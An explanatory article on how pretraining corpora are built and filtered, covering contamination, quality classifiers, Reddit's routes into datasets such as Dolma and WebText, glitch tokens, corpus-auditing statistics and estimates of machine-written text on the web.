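# Keeping low-quality web text such as Reddit out of pretraining corpora, and curating clean human writing

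## What a pretraining corpus is and what counts as contamination

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of building one, the model processes a huge body of text, called its corpus, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts that text better. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most of a model's knowledge comes from the corpus, and most corpora consist chiefly of web pages. Some of these pages are excellent, but others are spam, forum quarrels, machine-written filler or falsehoods. Developers put a lot of work into keeping such pages out, though how much this helps is disputed.

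### How pretraining works

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open English corpus of 2.3 trillion words, or 3.1 trillion tokens, so a token averages about three quarters of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over all positions. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, giving every token equal probability results in a loss of about 10.8. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained a billion-parameter model to a loss of 3.37, equivalent to an even choice among about 29 tokens.

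This procedure does not distinguish true text from false or civil text from abusive. Correctly predicting the next word in a libel lowers the loss exactly as much as doing so in a chemistry textbook. Any preference for one kind of text over another has to come from the choice of training text or from later training.

The pool is all the text available before filtering and mixing. The mixture is the proportion of training text drawn from each source in the pool. An epoch is one full pass over a set of text. The table shows what Soldaini and colleagues put into Dolma, and its last column gives each source's share of the total tokens.

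| Source | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81% |
| GitHub code | 210 | 411 | 13% |
| Reddit posts | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Scientific papers | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Public-domain books | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |

The training mixture need not follow these shares. A builder who wanted books to make up 1 per cent of a three-trillion-token training run would need 30 billion tokens of them. With only 6 billion available, the builder would have to train on the books for five epochs and on the rest of the text for about one. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four epochs.

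*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. The developers planned the training schedule around a single epoch but stopped the larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens, so it was not trained on about 7 per cent of the mixture. They followed this with midtraining, a shorter stage on more selected text. It used 100 billion tokens, combining the best of the pretraining material with mathematics, code and question-answering tasks.

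### Why nearly every corpus begins with Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a public archive of scraped web pages that is free to download and regularly updated. Soldaini and colleagues report that it collected over 250 billion pages between 2007 and February 2024. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the newest addition holds 2.14 billion pages, gathered from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, and that 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive.

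Builders start with Common Crawl mainly because of its size. The papers, books and encyclopedia articles in Dolma together supply about 80 billion tokens, under 3 per cent of the corpus. Anyone who needs trillions of tokens has to use web text, and the alternative to Common Crawl is to run their own crawler.

A raw crawl needs a lot of filtering before it can serve as a corpus, though. Soldaini and colleagues started with 175.1 terabytes of raw crawl. They reduced it to 27.7 terabytes, before any quality filtering, by dropping pages that were not in English and deleting paragraphs that recurred across pages, mostly headers and navigation menus. Few people would object to these removals, and the arguments are about the text that remains.

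### Four things that go by the name of contamination

Source contamination is the presence in a corpus of text that its builders do not want the model to learn from. Much of it is ordinary human writing, such as spam, abuse, idle forum chatter and conspiracy theories, produced without language models in mind. Whether it counts as contamination depends on what the builders want. For example, a team making a content moderator may want many examples of insults because the moderator has to recognise them.

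Machine-written text enters a corpus unintentionally when someone publishes a model's output on a page that a crawler later collects. Developers also add such text on purpose, and it is then usually called synthetic text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, lists large-scale synthetic data among the model's four main data sources. The two cases differ in whether the developer knows what the text is and where it came from. Mohri and colleagues expect the machine-written share of Common Crawl to grow but leave open whether that will do harm.

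Planted text is text that someone publishes to influence models. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners use to address language models, from its July 2026 crawl. A few of the files contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them. The writers were probably targeting live assistants rather than training runs, but the crawler still collected the files.

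Benchmark contamination is a different problem, in which the corpus contains questions or answers from the tests that developers later use to measure the model. This makes the scores too high, even though the text itself may be accurate, polite and well written. The usual remedy is to search the corpus for overlaps with the tests. The tools that Soldaini and colleagues built can load the test questions into an index and flag any matching text in the corpus.

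A single forum thread can contain both benchmark contamination and source contamination. Suppose a student posts a multiple-choice question on medical genetics that also appears in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across dozens of subjects. One reply confidently gives the wrong letter. Another calls the first replier an idiot, gives the right letter and explains why. The question with its correct answer is benchmark contamination. The wrong answer is source contamination, and many builders would count the insult as well. An overlap search would remove the question however good the discussion was, and a filter for abusive language might delete the correct reply but keep the wrong one.

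Mohri and colleagues ran a small check of how often the open web contradicts a test's answers. They matched Common Crawl pages to MMLU questions by keyword and had a language model sort the matches. For medical genetics, they found on average 2.80 pages that supported the correct answer, 0.23 that refuted it, and about 25 that did neither. The check covered only four subjects and relied on one model's judgement. It also looked for agreement with the answer rather than copies of the question, so it provides evidence about false claims in the crawl but almost none about benchmark contamination.

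Contamination can distort the choice of a quality filter. Builders often choose between filters by training a small model on each filter's output and comparing test scores, so a filter that lets leaked test questions through will look better than it is.

### What "quality" means

Builders who want to keep bad text out need some measure of good text, and the literature uses at least three.

One is likeness to reference text. The builder picks a set of documents known to be good, often Wikipedia and books, and trains a quality classifier, a small model that learns to tell them from ordinary crawl pages. Every page in the pool gets a score, and the highest scorers stay. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of an ideal classifier for a document x as

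s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the document under the reference set and p_web(x) its probability under the crawl. A high score therefore takes more than resemblance to the reference text. The page must also be unlike the rest of the web.

By another measure, text is good if models trained on it do better on benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues found that this measure often does not agree with likeness to a reference set. Stricter filtering generally improved their models' test scores, but for most reference sets it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text. The models were small (350 million parameters), but the result is enough to show that the two measures can disagree.

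The last is the absence of harmful content, which in practice usually means a low score from a classifier for profanity, insults and threats. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared such scores with those of a quality classifier that took Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference. The more toxic documents scored higher on quality, the opposite of what the team had expected. Books stood out for having well-formed sentences along with a good deal of swearing and sex. Academic papers scored low on quality, presumably because they do not look much like the reference set. Models trained on text with the low-quality documents removed did better on most tests but also produced more toxic output.

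Two invented documents illustrate the disagreement. The first is a forum thread in which someone asks why the circuit breaker trips whenever both heaters are on. The reply calls him a moron, then explains that two 1,500-watt heaters on a 120-volt circuit draw 25 amps through a breaker rated for 15. The second is a tidy article with an introduction and subheadings. It says that a breaker that trips often has worn out and should be replaced with one rated higher, which is advice that can start a house fire.

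The article is much more like Wikipedia than the rude reply is, but the result depends on the reference set, and the comparison doesn't check facts whichever set is used. One of the sets that Nait Saada and colleagues tested consists of answers from a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations, and the rude reply might do rather well against that set.

The order should reverse when the pages are judged by their effect on test scores. A single page won't change a benchmark score, so the comparison has to assume thousands of each kind. The replies would supply correct reasoning about current and load, while the articles would teach wrong answers to any question on the subject. If the benchmark had no such question, the articles might do no harm, or even help a little as examples of orderly prose.

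A toxicity filter meant to remove harmful content removes the reply and keeps the article, although only the article is dangerous. "Harmful" covers offensive, false and hazardous text, and a classifier trained on rude comments detects only offensive text. The original version of C4, a well-known cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl, dropped any page containing a word from a list of obscenities, so a single listed word in the reply would have been enough to exclude it.

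*QuRating*, by Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, divides quality more finely, using language models to judge texts separately for writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because they consider the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological". Readers who don't share that objection can still ask which measure someone used when they report that a corpus is of high quality.

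### From hand-chosen sources to the filtered web

The corpora of 2018 to 2020 were small, and people chose the sources by hand. According to figures compiled by Longpre and colleagues, the training text for Google's BERT was 76 per cent Wikipedia and 24 per cent books. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, a set that Held puts at about 10 billion tokens in the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*. C4 contained 175 billion tokens. The Pile, which combined 22 sources including papers, books, code and legal texts, had 387 billion.

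Corpora then grew to trillions of tokens. RedPajama v2 offered 30 trillion tokens of lightly cleaned Common Crawl. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a corpus of about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95 per cent of them from the web, and the 20.7 trillion tokens described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* include pages crawled as late as October 2025. Developers did not all move towards general web pages in the same way. Half the corpus of Google's PaLM was dialogue, a category that includes forums and social media as well as conversations. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so builders now choose filters instead of choosing individual books. Less is known about the leading commercial models, because their makers disclosed little. In 2024 Soldaini and colleagues noted that for some of these models not even the size of the corpus was public.

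### The claims in dispute

Curated text is text chosen by source, such as scientific papers and published books. Its advocates claim that it lets a model reach a given ability with less text and less computing. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) gives the common view that small, carefully chosen sets can rival much larger noisy ones. The experiments behind this view often concern filtered web pages, as in *TBDFiltering* (2026), where filtered text beat a random sample on eight tasks. Such experiments support filtering web text, but only indirectly support replacing it with papers and books.

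Proponents of filtering also claim that it makes models safer, since a model cannot easily repeat text it was never trained on. The best evidence so far concerns knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from pretraining as a test case, and the resulting models scored near chance on medical exams. We would need separate evidence to know whether filtering also changes how a model behaves.

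A view opposed to both is that large models gain from nearly all text. Mohri and colleagues conclude from their experiments that, with enough computing, training on unfiltered text works best. However, they project that the full crawl would overtake a standard filtered version only near 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs, and they accept that filtering still matters below that scale. They also expect false text that looks just like good writing to do harm at any scale, though they found little of it in the crawl. On safety, they cite Kenneth Li and colleagues, who argue that toxic behaviour is easier to remove in post-training if the pretraining data included toxic text.

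## How Reddit text enters a corpus and how to measure it

Reddit is a discussion site made up of themed forums called subreddits. A user starts a thread with a submission, which may be text or a link to another site, and others reply with comments. Readers vote posts up or down, and a post's score, which Reddit users call karma, is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

Reddit text reaches training corpora in several ways. Builders can download posts in bulk, web crawlers can collect Reddit's pages, and other sites copy or quote what its users write. Builders have also used Reddit votes to choose pages from other sites, which brings in Reddit users' tastes but little of their writing. Blocking one of these routes may leave the others open, and counting the text from only one will underestimate the total.

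### Bulk archives

Soldaini and colleagues built the Reddit part of Dolma from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts, using submissions and comments from December 2005 to March 2023. The archive also includes each post's score, its subreddit and whether its author or a moderator removed it, and builders can filter on all of these.

They first have to decide what counts as a document. A thread branches, since several people can answer the same comment, but a model reads text in a single line. The Dolma team tried three ways of flattening threads:

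- treating every submission and every comment as a separate document
- joining the comments of a thread into a dialogue and keeping the submission separate
- putting the submission and all its comments into one document

The Dolma team trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on each version of the Reddit data, and keeping posts and comments as separate documents gave the best test results. The team suspected that the artificial formatting added when joining them did some harm, but left this for later work. Comments in Dolma therefore appear without the question or remark that prompted them.

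The team then dropped a good deal of the material:

| Ground | What the team dropped |
|---|---|
| Length | Comments under 500 characters, submissions under 400, anything over 40,000 |
| Score | Comments with fewer than 3 net votes |
| Status | Posts that authors deleted, moderators removed or authors marked "over 18" |
| Subreddit | Everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits |
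| Language | Posts not in English |
| Personal data | Any post containing an email address, IP address or phone number |
| Copies | Exact repeats of a whole post, including jokes that users paste again and again |

The length rule excludes comments shorter than about 90 words, which removes nearly all one-line jokes and retorts. It would probably also exclude the rude but correct reply about two heaters from the previous section. The team gave two reasons for the score rule, neither of which concerns whether a comment is true: low-scoring comments are more likely to sit deep in a thread or to provoke heated exchanges.

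Reddit supplied 8.6 per cent of Dolma's documents but only 2.9 per cent of its tokens, because the average Reddit document had about 240 tokens, against 700 for the corpus as a whole. The Dolma paper gives the Reddit total as 89 billion tokens in one place and 80 billion in another; the lower figure would reduce the token share to 2.6 per cent. Reported Reddit shares of 9 per cent and 3 per cent can therefore describe the same corpus, depending on whether they count documents or tokens.

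### Crawled pages and copies on other sites

A general crawler that visits a Reddit thread saves the comments, usernames and menus together as one web page. These pages have no ready-made field for each comment's score, and general web filters do not check scores. A comment that Dolma's rules rejected in the archive could therefore still enter the corpus as part of a crawled page.

Dolma's 2.9 per cent figure for Reddit covers only the posts from Pushshift. Any Reddit pages in its Common Crawl text are counted as web pages, and if they made up 0.1 per cent of that text, they would add about 2.5 billion tokens. Reddit has since restricted crawlers, which affects new crawls but not the older snapshots that corpus builders still use. Dolma used 25 such snapshots, from 2020 to 2023.

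Copies on other sites are harder to trace. News articles quote threads, other sites repost popular answers, and programmers put Reddit data into public code repositories. One such repository lists the most active members of a single subreddit, and it may be how several Reddit usernames got into GPT-2's vocabulary. Reddit users also paste in song lyrics, news stories and error logs, so a match between a Reddit comment and another page does not show which came first.

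### Reddit votes as a filter for the rest of the web

GPT-2's corpus, WebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted pages that people had already sorted, but sorting a whole crawl by hand would have been too expensive, so they followed every outbound link on Reddit that had at least 3 karma. They treated the score as a sign that other users found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*).

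OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes how OpenAI built WebText. OpenAI collected the URLs from Reddit submissions up to December 2017 and removed duplicates. It excluded Wikipedia, which it already had as a separate set, and cleaned the remaining text with rules it did not disclose, leaving about 40 gigabytes.

The method takes little effort and uses the judgement of many people. But three net votes is a low threshold, and people vote for links for many reasons other than accuracy. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) also point out in *RealToxicityPrompts* that Reddit's users skew male, so a corpus chosen by their votes over-represents their interests.

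OpenAI never released WebText, but others repeated the procedure. OpenWebText, from 2019, holds about 8 million English documents longer than 128 tokens. EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2* extended the method to all Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020. Votes also shape corpora indirectly when builders use well-rated Reddit answers as good examples to train a quality classifier.

### What Gehman and colleagues found in WebText

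OpenWebText includes each page's URL, so researchers can look up who shared it on Reddit. Gehman and colleagues matched the URLs against Pushshift and recorded the subreddits where people had posted each one. They then checked which of those subreddits Reddit had banned (closed) or quarantined (limited access to).

RealToxicityPrompts found that at least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3 per cent, came from links shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, has no URLs, so the researchers searched its text for near-copies of OpenWebText documents. At least 2.3 million documents, about 29 per cent, were in both corpora, and at least 63,000 of these came from links shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, then under quarantine, and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit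 had banned.

All these figures are lower bounds, because the records of who posted what are incomplete. They also describe where people posted a link and don't directly measure what the page contains. Members of a hateful forum share ordinary newspaper articles, sometimes to mock them, and other subreddits may have shared the same articles. Still, the team found that pages from these subreddits were substantially more toxic on average than pages from others, as measured by Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is rude or abusive.

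By the same measure, 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText and 4.3 per cent of WebText were toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits when it built WebText. The blocklist plainly left a lot of toxic text in, but the comparison does not show that it was useless, because the two corpora cover different periods. Among documents in both corpora from news sites with a reliability rating, at least 12 per cent came from sites rated low or mixed.

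The same paper also tested model output, giving each model about 100,000 sentence openings and sampling 25 continuations of each. When the opening was harmless, GPT-2 had a 48 per cent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation. The chance was 60 per cent for GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on books, and 44 per cent for a model called CTRL when set to write in the style of Wikipedia.

Link-voted web text does not look especially bad in this comparison, though the models differ in more than their training text. A better-controlled experiment trained GPT-2 further on either toxic or non-toxic documents from OpenWebText. The chance of a toxic continuation rose to 77 per cent with the toxic documents and fell to 23 per cent with the non-toxic ones. Training on toxic text therefore clearly affects a model's output, but the paper does not isolate the effect of Reddit as a source.

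### Reddit usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary

Before training a model, a builder makes a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Byte-pair encoding starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats the search and merge many thousands of times. Common words become single tokens, and so does any odd string that occurs often enough in the sample.

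Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, found some of the odd strings by accident while studying embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens. A group of strange tokens lay close to the average of all the embeddings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", each with a leading space.

They asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, and it mostly failed. It returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "You're a jerk." for "StreamerBot". It refused to repeat other strings or answered with unrelated words, and some outputs varied between runs at a setting that should have made them constant. GPT-4 had similar trouble with at least one of the names. The programmer Simon Willison recorded it turning " davidjl" into "jndl" or "JDL".

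Readers of the post traced several of the names to r/counting, a subreddit whose members count up by posting one number after another. According to Willison, the user davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts there. One commenter suggested that the usernames became tokens because the sample OpenAI used to build the tokenizer contained these threads. The commenter also suggested that OpenAI later removed the threads from the training text because they were only numbers. Another suggested that the names came from the code repository with the list of top counters. Checking either account would require the tokenizer sample.

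Only some of the strange tokens come from Reddit. The follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* attributes ten to the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and others to a Japanese mobile game, Minecraft logs and code from online shops.

The mechanism is fairly well understood. A model learns a token's input embedding from the token's appearances in training. If the token never appears, its embedding stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the rest of the model isn't trained to handle it. Frequency counts fit this explanation. *Glitch token catalog* counted how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contained each GPT-2 token, and most of the rarest tokens its author tested caused erratic output. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists a count of zero for both " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan".

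Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned these observations into a general test. In most models the input and output embeddings are separate, and the test looks for input embeddings of unusually small length. Some models, GPT-2 among them, use one set of embeddings for both purposes. For these, the researchers take the average output embedding u of some tokens known to be unused and compute, for every token i with embedding E_i,

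C_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖).

A value near zero means the token's embedding points in the same direction as those of the unused tokens. The researchers take the most suspicious 2 per cent of the vocabulary and prompt the model to repeat each token. They count a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1 per cent.

They found such tokens in every model they tested, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. How many a model had depended a good deal on whether its tokenizer and the model itself had learned from similar text:

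| Model | Tokenizer | Under-trained tokens, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | its own, built from the corpus used to train the model | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 |

" SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although their vocabulary comes from GPT-2. Developers who adopt an existing tokenizer and train on different text inherit tokens that rarely appear in their own corpus.

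If a tokenizer is built from unfiltered text, removing Reddit from the corpus will leave it with tokens for strings that never appear in the training data. Building the tokenizer from a sample of the filtered text avoids most of this problem. Land and Bartolo also recommend checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run.

Reddit usernames in a model's vocabulary are weak evidence about what the model was trained on. They show that the tokenizer's sample contained the names, but if the model can't repeat them, that suggests its training text mostly did not. They also don't show that the sample contained much Reddit text, because a token can come from a single document. Land and Bartolo traced several strange tokens to single documents in the public tokenizer sample of StarCoder2, a family of code models.

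### Counting and searching a corpus

An auditor who has the corpus can measure these things directly. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) ran sixteen analyses on ten English corpora, using tools built on counting and searching.

To count, the tools split a corpus into pieces, tally each piece separately and add up the results. Some tallies would need too much memory, such as one of every ten-token sequence in a corpus. For these the tools replace each sequence with a hash, a short code computed from the text, and count the hashes. Two different sequences occasionally get the same hash, which costs a little accuracy. To search, the tools use an index that records which documents contain each word, so that a query does not have to read the whole corpus. The main results were these:

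| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | About 50% of documents in RedPajama, and over 60% in the Pile, whose builders repeated some sources on purpose |
| Largest website | Under 0.05% of pages in C4, over 5% in mC4 (its larger relative) |
| Toxic documents | Between 1% and 16.5%, depending on the corpus, according to a classifier |
| Personal data | An estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers in mC4 |
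| Benchmark questions | Little or none for 67 of 82 test sets, but every question of one test set in RedPajama |

Counting by domain is the easiest check for Reddit. The auditor extracts the domain, such as reddit.com, from each document's URL and totals the documents and tokens for each domain. Both totals are useful because document length varies widely, so they can rank domains differently. In C4, the *New York Times* site supplied the most pages, while Google's patent site supplied the most tokens. The longest document in the Pile and RedPajama was an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, as much text as more than 100,000 of Dolma's Reddit posts.

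A domain count needs page addresses, and only five of the ten corpora had them. Even with addresses, it misses copied text because it records the site that hosted the text, not the site where someone wrote it. A Reddit thread quoted in a newspaper counts under the newspaper's domain, and a list of Reddit usernames in a code repository counts under GitHub's. A corpus like WebText could show almost no Reddit, although Reddit users' votes chose every page in it, because each page counts under its own domain.

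To look for copies, an auditor can take a random set of comments from a Reddit archive, pick a distinctive run of perhaps a dozen words from each, and search the corpus for those runs. The wording needs to be distinctive because common sequences would match pages that have nothing to do with Reddit. When Elazar and colleagues listed the most frequent ten-token sequences, they found mostly rows of dashes and dots, along with stock phrases from blogging software.

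Exact search also fails when a site has changed a few words. Near-duplicate search handles such changes better by giving similar documents similar codes, then comparing only documents whose codes match. Gehman and colleagues used this method to find the overlap between WebText and OpenWebText. It still tends to miss translations and free paraphrases, and it will not match a long article to a document it quotes only briefly, because the two are not similar enough overall.

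To check for pages chosen by votes, the auditor can match the corpus's URLs against an archive of Reddit submissions, as Gehman and colleagues did. This finds pages that Reddit users shared, but it can't establish whether the builders chose them for that reason.

### Classifying documents by topic and format

Often the concern is forum writing on any site, not just Reddit. A list of domains is a poor way to find it, because a great many small sites run forums. An auditor can instead train a classifier, or instruct a language model, to label each document by topic, such as medicine or football, and by format, such as news report, manual or discussion thread. A corpus builder can then treat a medical forum differently from a medical textbook, even though they share a topic. The format label can also catch a reposted Reddit thread that a domain count would miss, though it doesn't identify Reddit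 as the source.

When forum threads are rare in a corpus, false positives can make up much of what a classifier flags. The auditor should label a few hundred documents by hand and use them to correct the estimate. In an invented example, a classifier recognises 90 per cent of forum threads and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. If the true share of forum threads is p, it will flag 0.90p + 0.02(1 − p) of the corpus. If it flags 5 per cent, the true share is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4 per cent, and nearly 40 per cent of the flagged documents are not forum threads.

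Counts based on text patterns also need to be checked by reading a sample of the matches. Elazar and colleagues searched for personal data using strings shaped like email addresses and phone numbers, then read 100 matches of each kind in each corpus. All the email matches they read in OSCAR, a corpus of web pages, were real addresses, but only 9 per cent of the phone number matches they read in the Stack, a corpus of code, were real numbers. Toxicity figures also vary with the method. Across the corpora, a word-based measure put the share of toxic documents at between 0.01 and 16.6 per cent, while the classifier put it at between 1 and 16.5 per cent.

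### Reading a random sample

Reading documents is slow, but it can turn up things nobody thought to search for. Elazar and colleagues noticed that C4 contained millions of runs of ten question marks and read 100 documents that had them. In 68 of these, the writer had typed the question marks for emphasis. A rule that deleted every such page as damaged text would have removed mostly informal human writing.

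A random sample also gives an estimate with a known margin of error. All the numbers in the following example are invented. An auditor draws 10,000 documents at random and finds that 120 are Reddit text, counting both Reddit's own pages and copies elsewhere. The estimated share is p = 120/10,000 = 1.2 per cent. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.012 × 0.988 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0011,

and the 95 per cent interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 1.0 to 1.4 per cent.

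That figure is a share of documents. If the Reddit documents average 240 tokens, they contain 28,800 tokens. If the average over the whole sample is 800, the sample contains 8 million tokens, and Reddit makes up 0.36 per cent of them. The interval above does not apply to this token share, which also depends on how much document lengths vary. An auditor who mainly wants the token share can pick random token positions and read the document around each one, which selects documents in proportion to their length.

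If 90 of the 120 documents came from Reddit's own site and the other 30 were copies on other sites, a domain count of the same sample would give 0.9 per cent and miss a quarter of the Reddit documents.

Few people will read 10,000 documents, and smaller samples are much less precise. With 500 documents, 6 of them from Reddit, the estimate is again 1.2 per cent, but the interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.6 per cent. Finding none in 300 documents rules out only shares above roughly 1 per cent. A small sample will show what kinds of text a corpus contains, but measuring a rare source takes a large sample or an automatic method checked by hand.

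The sample should also come from the text used to train the model. If the builder in the example trained for two epochs on the Reddit documents and one on everything else, Reddit's share of the training tokens would double to about 0.72 per cent, although the pool had not changed.

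## Machine-written and planted text on the open web

Domain counts and topic classifiers can show that a page came from a gardening site and is about roses, but not whether a person wrote it. Corpus builders could ignore that question until OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, because nearly every page in a crawl had a human author. Afterwards anyone could publish fluent prose with little effort, so corpus builders who wanted human writing had to check for authorship as well as quality.

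The usual filters do little to remove machine-written text. Chatbot output is generally tidy, grammatical and polite, so a classifier that favors text that resembles Wikipedia will tend to keep it, and a toxicity filter will find few insults in it.

Builders worry that unmarked machine text contains errors that are hard to spot, and that a model trained on it will pick up the habits of earlier models. Some of those habits already show up in the crawl. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) looked at pages published since ChatGPT's release and found that em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent.

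### How much of the crawl is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text written or edited by a language model. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

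| Pages, August 2026 | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the 0.001% of domains most central in the web's links | 11.6% |
| On the 90% of domains least central | 27.5% |

These figures include pages that a person drafted and a chatbot polished, so they overstate the amount of text that models wrote from scratch.

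Detectors make many mistakes, and most of the work in the study went into correcting for them. The researchers used Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled human and machine text, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They set both to flag 1 per cent of human-written test documents, then ran them on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when practically every flag had to be an error. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of the bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates probably triggered them. Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, which supports the assumption that people wrote them.

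Visokay and colleagues estimated how much machine text the detectors miss by testing them on collections of known machine output. Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of the English machine text in one large collection but only 36 per cent of the non-English text in another. The correction works like the one for forum threads in the previous section, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

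The published interval for the overall share, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, looks too narrow for two reasons. By the statistical model's estimate, Binoculars was about as likely to flag a human page as a machine-written one on the real web, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. The non-English figure also relies on a single test collection, which has output from 2023-era models and no French, Spanish or Japanese.

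Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used the same open detector and got a much lower figure. They took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots, and 10 per cent of the July 2026 sample showed significant signs of machine authorship. They did not correct this share for detector errors. If the detector missed 28 per cent of machine text and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human text, the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13 per cent. That is still far below 32.8 per cent, so most of the gap must have other causes. The Pew team chose a threshold that matched a commercial detector's verdicts, and the two teams also extracted and selected text differently. Estimates from a tenth to a third are defensible for English pages in mid-2026.

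The share among new pages is higher, because a crawl also collects old ones. In Pew Research Center's July 2026 sample, 35 per cent of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of machine authorship. Pew notes in its methodology that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have such a date, and that these are not a random subset. It compares its result with that of Dolezal and colleagues (2026), who used Internet Archive data and classified 35 per cent of newly published websites in mid-2025 as machine-written or machine-assisted. Pew's figure covers pages dated since late 2022, including early ones from when machine text was rarer, so the share among pages published in 2026 is presumably above 35 per cent.

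### How much of Reddit is machine-written

These crawl studies provide little evidence about Reddit. Many social media platforms block crawlers, and when a crawl does include a comment thread, the detector scores the whole thread as one document.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, worked from bulk archives instead. They collected 38 million comments and 4 million submissions posted in 51 large subreddits from January 2022 to December 2024. Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, is unreliable on short texts, so they kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left about 9 million comments. They counted a text as machine-written only if the detector gave it at least a 99 per cent probability of being so.

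The strict threshold matters because it can sharply reduce false positives. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that Fast-DetectGPT had a false-positive rate on one benchmark of 23 per cent at a threshold of 50 per cent, and 1.7 per cent at a threshold of 95 per cent. Another detector, LLMDet, still flagged three quarters of human texts at the higher threshold.

La Cava and colleagues, using a cautious method, describe machine text on Reddit as marginal overall. The highest monthly shares of comments flagged as machine-written were 8.5 per cent in r/teenagers, 7.7 per cent in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3 per cent in r/askscience, while r/politics never went above 1.3 per cent. Some of the r/teenagers flags were probably false, because the figures there were high throughout the period, which began eleven months before ChatGPT's release. The method's 99 per cent threshold will also miss a good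 deal of machine text.

Machine-written comments received about as many votes as human ones, and sometimes more. So a minimum score, such as the three votes Dolma's builders required, would do little to keep them out.

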